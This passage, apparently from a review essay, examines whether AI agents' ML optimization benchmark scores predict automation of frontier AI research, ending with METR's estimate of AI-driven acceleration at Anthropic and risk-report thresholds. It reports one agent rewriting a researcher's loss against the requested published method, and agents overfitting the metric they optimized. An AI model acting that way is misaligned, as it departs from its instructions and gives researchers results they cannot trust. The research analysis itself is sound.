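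In Centaur, CMA-ES runs the search but consults a language model on 30 percent of trials. The model receives the optimizer's internal state and can override its proposal. In one case, it replaced a batch size of 61 with 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose an attention pattern that needs less memory. Centaur had the best result in the study without editing any code. It also did well with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that it consulted on only 10 percent of trials, reaching 0.9744 in two runs.

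### Results with later models

In May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues added more runs and two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also cautioned readers about the original results, which rested on only three runs per method. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) covers autoresearch runs with Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it compares them with a system that combines several language models, so it doesn't show whether any of these three models would beat TPE.

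The best evidence from a later model comes from a different kind of task, improving models that make predictions from tables of data. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 for this. When the agent edited the code in an autoresearch loop for 50 rounds, it ended 0.1 percent behind TPE, a classical optimizer, on average over four datasets. In a second setup, the agent wrote alternative versions of each part of the program, such as the preprocessing or the training optimizer, and TPE chose among them while also tuning the usual settings. This combination beat TPE alone by 1.3 percent. The agent's alternatives were mostly known techniques, and different combinations won on different datasets, so much of the gain came from having more options to search.

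There are few results on the newest models. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) compares seven language models on five problems in which the agent has to find good inputs to a system and sees only the resulting scores. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.591 and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 0.584, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily search much better. But these problems leave little scope for rewriting a training algorithm, and stronger models would be more likely to beat TPE on problems that allowed this.

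### How far tuning alone can go

A more direct control is to compare the same agent with full freedom and with permission only to tune. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6. In its benchmark, the agent starts from the best published model on each of 20 scientific problems and has eight GPUs for 12 hours. In the control, the agent could run automatic searches over the program's existing settings but could not change the loss or the architecture. The table shows the improvement over the published model on the six problems with a control run. The full-freedom figures are averages of four runs.

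| Problem | Baseline tuned before publication | Full freedom | Tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT: astronomical events | Yes | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval: DNA activity | No | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD: dark-matter signals | No | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub: chemical mixtures | Yes | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench: images of Mars | Yes | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta: electric power grids | Yes | 47.9% | 4.6% |

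On the two problems with untuned baselines, tuning alone achieved nearly half of the full gain. On three of the four with tuned baselines, it achieved only about a tenth, and on the fourth, ATAT, the gains were too small to compare meaningfully. Six problems are not many, but the pattern makes sense because a tuned program has less to gain from further tuning. An agent that beats an untuned baseline may therefore have done little that an optimizer couldn't do.

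*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports a similar result from industry. The hand-tuned baseline took four engineer-weeks. An agent that could change only settings and architecture reached 0.98 times the baseline's result, and one that could also edit the rest of the code reached 1.10 times. A system of three agents averaged 1.63 times, but its advantage over the single agent comes from its organization as well as from access to the code.

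A gain beyond tuning may still not involve a new method. On Mars-Bench, Zhong and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from replacing one well-known object detector, RetinaNet, with another, Faster R-CNN. In two of four runs on PFDelta, the agent rewrote the physical error that the benchmark measures so that the model could learn from it directly, which required some understanding of the problem. The agent improved the result by about 65 percent in those runs and by about 30 percent in the other two.

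Other studies also find that agents mostly combine known parts. In *AutoRSE* (2026), agents try to improve recommender systems, and their final programs averaged 2.42 on a novelty scale from 0 to 4. More novel programs tended to have larger gains, with a correlation of 0.79, but as in AI4AI-Bench, better agents may produce both more novel programs and larger gains. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent raised the accuracy of an image classifier by 27 percentage points using ideas it selected and adapted from published papers.

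### Whether supplied code anchors agents

Anchoring means staying close to a starting point even when something less similar would be better. If supplied code anchors agents, an agent that only tunes that code in an optimization task might have designed something quite different if it had started from an empty directory.

An agent's edits can narrow over time in a way that looks like anchoring. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran autoresearch with Claude Opus 4.7 for hundreds of rounds on four language-model tasks. The edited lines stayed as varied as before, but the number of distinct kinds of edit fell by 50 to 70 percent. On the pretraining task, the first 50 or so rounds included a broad mix of changes to the optimizer, architecture and data. By round 200, 74 percent of the accepted edits adjusted the learning-rate schedule or optimizer settings, for instance by lengthening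 the warm-up from 200 steps to 220.

He and colleagues attribute this narrowing to three causes other than anchoring. Language models have seen many examples of learning-rate changes, so they propose them often. Small adjustments also pass the acceptance test more reliably than structural changes, which can bring larger gains but often make the program worse. Finally, the agent sees its accepted edits and proposes more like them. He and colleagues kept the starting code the same but favored rare kinds of edit, rejected near-repeats, and undid changes that failed on separate tests. Most of the narrowing disappeared, so the supplied code alone can't have caused it.

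*When Context Hurts* (Vigraham, 2026) comes closer to testing anchoring, using a controlled experiment. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents worked on ten software design tasks, with or without another team's finished code. Vigraham measured what share of the known design choices each team discussed. For designing a machine learning training pipeline, the average share was 36 percent without the code and 26 percent with it. The code lowered the average share on nine of the ten tasks, and the drop was individually statistically significant on four of them.

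The exception was a rate limiter, a program that restricts how often users can send requests. Without help, the teams nearly always chose the standard design and discussed 3 percent of the alternatives. They discussed 37 percent when given another team's code and 39 percent when given an unrelated document, so the code's content probably didn't cause the increase.

The experiment is good evidence that supplied code can narrow the options agents consider, but it doesn't show that their programs were worse. A team that discusses fewer options may still choose the right one. The agents also used a model from May 2025, and they were designing software, not improving a metric. Anthropic's harder training test did ask models to improve a metric, and two of them apparently finished with slower programs after starting from better code. But Anthropic had also changed the prompt.

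Telling agents not to rely on the baseline seems to help some of them. Zhong and colleagues told agents to study the literature first, look for the strongest available methods instead of anchoring on the supplied one, and try bold ideas before tuning. The average improvement rose from 10.4 to 20.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4 to 8.1 percent for GPT-5.4 in Codex. On the power-grid problem, however, GPT-5.4 went from 4.6 percent better than the baseline to 12.8 percent worse. The instructions also told agents to keep all the GPUs busy and review their strategy every hour, so the separate effect of the advice about the baseline is unknown.

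A clearer test would use two starting programs that perform equally well but have different designs, because agents given only one program may keep its design simply because it is good. For the toy task, one group of agents might get a script that trains a small transformer, and another a script that trains a recurrent network with the same validation loss and running time. A third group would get only the data and the validation command. If the first two groups kept the designs they received while the third mostly chose one of the two, that would be strong evidence of anchoring. If the agents that kept the less popular design also ended with slower programs, the anchoring would have hurt their results.

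### When tuning is the right first move

A competent researcher often begins by tuning too. Changing the learning rate takes seconds and rarely breaks anything, while a new loss function may need days of debugging. Tuning the baseline also makes later comparisons fair. If an agent tries 50 settings for its new method and leaves the baseline at its defaults, the new method may score higher only because of the extra tuning.

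Some agents tune too little. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports that instructions on hyperparameter tuning improved the results of AIDE, an agent for machine learning tasks, on most of the nine data science competitions tested. The gains were largest where the baseline had left the most room for improvement, and results changed little where it was already strong. An agent that tunes a weak baseline and moves on when the gains stop is working sensibly, so a high share of tuning edits is not by itself a sign of poor research.

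Tuning becomes a problem when the agent continues after the useful gains have run out. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 300 rounds of edits lowered the pretraining loss by 0.142 on the data the agent was optimizing for, but by only 0.058 on other text. A control that picked at random from edits the model had proposed at the start lowered the two losses by 0.073 and about 0.057. Learning from the results of earlier rounds therefore added almost nothing on other text. On the other three tasks, the agent beat the random control by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on separate tests. Improvements normally shrink somewhat when a test uses different data, but the random control's shrank much less than the agent's.

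### A reviewer's procedure

To judge a claimed improvement, a reviewer should first compare the submission with the supplied code and label each change by what it affects. A language model can do most of the labeling, but a second labeler should check a sample. In a check of 200 edits, He and colleagues found close agreement between a language model and a set of keyword rules (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Labels show only what changed, so the reviewer also has to remove the important changes one at a time and measure how much of the gain disappears.

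The next step is to run a control with the same budget, in which the same agent, or an optimizer such as TPE, tunes the supplied program's settings without changing its method. Training length should be one of those settings, because a submission that trains for twelve hours ought to beat a baseline that stops after 46 minutes. When a submission adds something the supplied program lacks, such as training after pruning, the reviewer should also test the supplied method with that addition.

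Suppose that in the toy task the agent's script takes 360 seconds and the tuning-only control takes 450. Tuning can then account for up to 150 of the 240 seconds saved. If the agent's script takes 440 seconds without its new loss term, the term accounts for most of the remaining 90 seconds. If it still takes 365, most of those 90 seconds come from something else, perhaps a faster data loader.

The reviewer should then run the submitted source code from a clean start, as Chi and colleagues do, without the agent's trained weights, stored results or temporary files. Several runs with different random seeds are better than one, especially when the gain is small. The final measurement should use data the agent never had access to. If the claim is about training methods in general, the reviewer should also test the change on a larger model or a second dataset.

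These steps can show that a change in method caused the improvement, but finding out whether the method is new requires a literature search. The Sokoban agents would pass every experimental check, because imitation beats the supplied algorithm there. The search would then turn up DAgger, an existing imitation method.

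## Judging whether work at frontier labs is mostly improvement of existing code

The agents that solved Sokoban started with a working repository, a fixed measure of success and as many test runs as they could fit into four hours. A researcher at a frontier AI company often has none of these. If that researcher's job is mostly work other than optimization, even an accurate optimization score may predict little about automating it.

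People debating this often merge three questions whose answers can differ: whether researchers mostly edit existing code, whether most progress has come from small gains, and whether choosing what to try is the hard part. For example, a researcher may spend a month editing existing code to test one radical idea. A company may advance through many small gains and still struggle to choose which changes to try, because each full-scale trial is expensive.

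### What researchers ask agents to do

Some of the most direct public evidence on daily work comes from *ARE-bench* by Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026). They recruited researchers who use AI agents in their own projects and collected their session records and project files. For each of 75 tasks, they picked one real request from a session, restored the files to their state at that moment, and summarized the earlier requests that still applied. The agent has to carry out the request, and a language model grades the result against a hidden checklist of about 16 items. The agent succeeds only if every item passes.

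None of these tasks starts from an empty directory. The agent finds 41 files on average, including outdated versions and the remains of failed attempts. But the requests cover much more than code, as the checklists show:

| Stage of research | Tasks that include it (of 75) | Share of checklist items | All items in the stage passed | Estimated pass rate per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of literature and problem | 26 | 9% | 78% | 94% |
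| Design of experiments | 41 | 23% | 59% | 92% |
| Data and environment | 20 | 4% | 86% | 94% |
| Code | 32 | 18% | 71% | 95% |
| Execution | 33 | 15% | 57% | 90% |
| Analysis | 34 | 8% | 71% | 88% |
| Writing | 31 | 23% | 62% | 95% |

The fourth column is an average over seven models. The last column is a rough estimate that treats the items as independent and uses the average number of items per task.

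Code makes up less than a fifth of the checklist, and 43 of the 75 tasks have no code items. Code and execution, which includes running and debugging experiments, together make up a third. Supplied files are therefore realistic, but a test that measures only how well the final program performs leaves out most of what these researchers wanted.

Lin and colleagues report that design and execution were among the three hardest stages for every model. Stages have different numbers of items, which distorts this comparison. Work on data and environments looks easiest partly because a task has only about two such items, compared with nearly seven for code. Measured per item, code and writing are easiest and analysis is hardest, although the differences are small.

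The best agent, GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, completed 66 percent of the ARE-bench tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code completed 57 percent. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every item. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 93 percent of the items on an average task, and most of its failed runs missed only one or two. This all-or-nothing scoring also exaggerates the contrast with older tests. Qwen3.8-Max completed 38 percent of the ARE-bench tasks but scored 93 percent on a version of PaperBench that grades only the code. Because PaperBench gives partial credit, it is fairer to compare that score with the 85 percent of ARE-bench items that the model passed.

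Many failures involved something the researcher had already decided. When Lin and colleagues counted only checklist items that follow from the request itself and from general professional standards, three of the models each completed about 69 percent of tasks. Adding the requirements found in earlier decisions and project files lowered this to between 28 and 40 percent. The added items evidently test a different ability, because the three models were practically tied on the shorter checklist and up to 12 points apart on the longer one. Some drop was expected anyway, since a task counts as complete only if it meets every item.

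In one task, a researcher is reproducing a published method for matching photographs to a three-dimensional scene, and part of the training loss is stuck at zero. Two agents got the training to work. The first kept to the paper's method and passed all 20 items. The second changed how the loss measures distance and how the program labels overlapping regions, and passed 16. Changing the loss was a legitimate way to raise the score in AI4AI-Bench, but here it was a mistake because the researcher wanted the published method.

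The same project included both building and improving. The method's official repository contained only a README file, so the code had to be written from the paper alone, and the repair request came after training had begun. Whether researchers start from existing code can therefore depend on the stage of the project.

ARE-bench is not a representative sample of daily work, even for the people recruited for it. Lin and colleagues kept only requests of medium or high difficulty with checkable outcomes, which excludes trivial edits and vague discussions. The benchmark also omits any work that people did without an agent. The team works at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and several Chinese universities. One task is to revise a review article on a form of cell death, and only eight tasks need a GPU. The mix of work at Anthropic or OpenAI could be quite different.

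### Work inside frontier companies

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks, in six categories, that make up research at a frontier company. (O\*NET is a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks.) The list includes watching training runs and rescuing those that go wrong, keeping large clusters working, and deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. An agent that speeds up a single script does only a few of these tasks. The list comes from a literature review and brainstorming, and it doesn't give the share of time each task takes.

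Those shares limit how much AI can speed up research. If researchers spend half their time on work that resembles an optimization task, and AI does all of it instantly, the same staff can work at most twice as fast. If the share is 90 percent, they can work at most ten times as fast. Both figures assume that nobody has to wait for computing power. The same calculation applies to speeding up a GPU kernel that takes up only part of a program's running time.

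In *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), eight researchers described their tasks and predicted which ones AI would take over. They considered engineering easier to automate than generating ideas. Yet most predicted that an AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate AI research, so they presumably saw engineering as a real constraint. They also asked for harder, more open-ended tests. Eight people are too few to represent the field, which disagrees widely about automation. Forecasts of when AI will do all of a researcher's tasks range from years to centuries, according to Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*.

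More recent accounts from companies describe a lot of work on existing code. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the models helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations," which move existing programs to a new language or platform. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at LinkedIn improved the main metric of 28 out of 100 production pipelines. These examples show that improving existing code is real and valuable work, but they don't show its share of the total, and companies naturally publicize the projects that went well.

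Staff surveys could fill this gap, but the published ones mostly ask about overall productivity, which doesn't separate faster editing from better decisions about what to run. A forum post, *wunan's shortform*, quotes an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median speedup of 2× and a mean above 3×. The post questions these figures because an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. METR raised the same problem in its review of Anthropic's February risk report and criticized the granularity of the survey's questions.

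Epoch AI suggests two better methods: asking researchers about the speedup on each task in its list, and sorting a company's internal usage logs by task. The logs would be especially useful because they don't depend on anyone's memory. A company could publish the percentage for each task without revealing any of its research.

### Small gains and large ones

Even a complete record of how researchers spend their time wouldn't show which work produced the progress. Studies of this often use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the computation needed to reach the same performance. Because gains multiply, a method's share of total progress is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

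In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed 230 published models and estimated a total gain of roughly 20,000-fold over about a decade. They attributed a factor of about 7 to the transformer, or 20 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, four fifths of the progress came from everything else, which supports the view that research advances mostly by small steps.

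Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion through experiments. They trained small models with and without individual improvements, such as newer optimizers and ways of representing word positions. Most changed the required computation by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time) with a transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9.

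The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation, rising from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss became harder to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing the budget between model size and training text, multiplied that gain by 3.7, and all the smaller improvements together multiplied it by another 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain.

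The extrapolation is the weakest part of this argument. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the budgets in question. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930 instead of 3,360, but the large changes made up about the same share of it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference between the two trends by 25 percent in either direction.

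The older estimate, which they cite as 22,000, is still 6.5 times their total. Unmeasured small improvements could explain the difference, but even if they explained all of it, the two large changes would still account for 72 percent of the gain. The 22,000 may also be wrong. Ho acknowledges a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his study estimated.

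The choice of baseline affects these studies as much as it affects a speedup. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency seems to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison efficiency does not grow. Researchers at a frontier company already have the transformer, so the gains they can still make through small improvements may bear little relation to past gains measured from 2012.

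Chinchilla scaling also shows why the three questions need separate answers. Adopting it can mean changing just two numbers in a training program, the size of the model and the amount of text. The benefit was large at large scale, but at small scale the old and new rules gave similar results, so an agent that tested only small models would have had little reason to choose the new one. The hard part was knowing that the established rule deserved another look and doing the training runs to check it.

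### Data and computing power

Progress comes from better data as well as changes to the model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with published recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer data brought a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and newer model recipes a gain of 3.7, so data accounted for about two thirds of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The later collections were larger and more carefully filtered, for example with a classifier trained to pick out useful text.

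Many optimization tasks don't let the agent improve the data. In autoresearch, the agent may not edit the file that prepares the data. This rule makes results comparable, but it excludes what may have been the largest source of gains. Singularity-Bench does allow changes to the data, and Opus 5.5 won the benchmark's mid-training task because of how it chose and prepared data.

Patel and Han give several reasons for caution. Careful filtering may help a small model more than a large one, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They tested on only ten benchmarks, all fairly easy, and didn't study synthetic data. They also argue that many model changes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by preventing crashes and saving memory. A comparison of small models misses almost all of that benefit.

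Frontier progress has also depended on spending. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train the top models in its data rose nearly 5,000-fold. It estimates the gain from methods shared across the industry at roughly 7.5-fold to 11-fold, depending on its assumptions, and calls the contribution of technical progress at the frontier modest. Technical progress mattered more for small, efficient models. Engineering also helped make the larger training runs possible, so the growth in computing power is partly the work of people who improve existing systems.

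The older estimates omit some important advances. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is hard to express as a reduction in pretraining computation. FlashAttention makes training faster without reducing the number of operations, so the estimates don't include it. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach later looked at actual training time and found such improvements relatively minor. He estimates progress of about 1.6× a year with data and model size fixed.

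There are also signs that methods matter more now than a few years ago. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, mentions new attention designs, recent success with reinforcement learning, and the growing use of Muon. Muon, an optimizer, produced one of the large early improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a small optimization contest, and researchers went on to use it elsewhere.

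These studies don't support the claim that frontier progress came mostly from small edits to model code. Progress could still have been incremental, through continued improvements to data, training recipes and infrastructure. Ho thinks data quality and a few scale-dependent changes were both important, but says neither fully explains the numbers. He considers data the better explanation for recent progress, because capabilities rose in the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

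### Whether choosing what to try is the hard part

A researcher can compensate for poor judgment by making more attempts, as long as each one is quick. In Karpathy's two-day autoresearch run, one experiment in 35 led to an improvement. At five minutes per experiment, that is about three hours of computing per success, and an agent with twice the hit rate would save only an hour and a half. If each experiment took a week, a success would take eight months on average, and doubling the hit rate would save four months. The same difference in judgment would therefore be far more valuable on a large training run than on autoresearch, where it would hardly matter.

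Small experiments can't always replace large ones. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important method may look unimpressive at small scale, and that some methods might even make small models worse. Researchers must therefore decide which small results to trust and which apparent failures to test at larger scale, a decision that an optimization task with a fixed model size doesn't require.

Evidence so far suggests that current models are weaker at such choices than at implementation. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) found that the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR later found that Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on Sunlight, another open-ended task, which is consistent with this weakness. Two tasks are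 limited evidence, though, and models have improved quickly on the abilities that researchers have been able to measure.

For earlier agents, implementing ideas was harder than choosing them. The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym usually failed to beat the baseline even after it was given the human researchers' idea. As agents get better at implementing ideas, choosing them becomes a larger share of the remaining difficulty.

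### How much an optimization score predicts

There is a strong case for expecting optimization scores to predict a lot. Researchers usually work with existing files, and faster training code lets them run more experiments for the same money. Much of the work on data also has the form of an optimization task. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could test many past improvements in data by training models on different collections and comparing the results. If that is right, the large contribution of data is no obstacle to automation. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly argues that a shortage of data would slow AI-driven progress but not stop it from accelerating.

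The opposing argument is that the tasks leave out parts of the work, because a designer has already chosen the problem, the measure and the scale of the experiments. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling mattered most at budgets too large for any benchmark. Agents also get less impressive results in large codebases and unfinished projects than in a single tidy script. An agent could master every published optimization task, and a company could still have to wait for the same expensive training runs.

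Both sides can agree that high scores mean engineering takes less work, but they disagree about whether engineering is the bottleneck in research. A company could test this by giving some of its teams much more AI help with coding, while keeping their computing budgets fixed, and comparing how many useful findings each team produces in six months. If the assisted teams soon run out of computing power or good ideas, further gains in optimization scores will matter little to them.

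Experts were divided on the wider issue even before this year's models. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's CSET, describes some observers who expect the use of AI in research to lead to full automation and others who see it as an ordinary extension of software tools. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is in the first group. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he estimates a more than 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

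### From task scores to conclusions about automated research

Anthropic's early training test could only rule out an automated researcher, so it stopped being informative on this question once Claude far exceeded the expert's speedup. METR also faulted the February risk report for leaving out the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research long before automating all of it.

Anthropic now pays more attention to how fast its models improve. Its main measure is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Because the index measures what research produces, Anthropic can use it without knowing whether that research consists of editing code or having ideas. But the index rises for many reasons, including larger training runs, and it shows an acceleration only after the acceleration has begun.

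For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

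METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the rate has doubled, AI would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. He adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Like optimization tasks, the index therefore provides little evidence about work whose success is hard to define.

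These results fit what most of Owen's interviewees predicted in 2024. By November 2025, Claude had nearly saturated Anthropic's engineering tasks, and over the following year the company's progress sped up. The timing doesn't prove that better engineering was the cause, and METR believes factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Uncertainty this large makes it hard for a company to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, but no available measure can reliably distinguish 1.97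 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

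METR still uses an optimization task and limits its conclusion accordingly. METR (2026) relied mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and information from Anthropic when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks." It treated full automation of AI research as a separate question and considered it unlikely, though with some uncertainty. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had also used scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. More benchmarks make the estimate of verifiable skills more reliable, but the questionnaire and interview are more likely to reveal what the models still can't do in practice.

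OpenAI describes its goal in terms of jobs. According to Lermen (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts an autonomous research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. A speedup on a fixed program could not confirm either prediction. An intern has to understand a vague request, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and report a disappointing result honestly. These skills are closer to what ARE-bench tests than to what a speedrun tests.

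Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex codebase merged very-high-effort code on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. Merged code is better evidence of useful work than a benchmark score, because somebody wanted the change and was willing to maintain it. But Codex is a software product, and its developers can produce four times as many large changes without discovering anything about how to train a better model. A comparable record for research would have to track each experiment from the proposal to the decision to use or abandon the result, and note whether a person or a model made the choice at each step.
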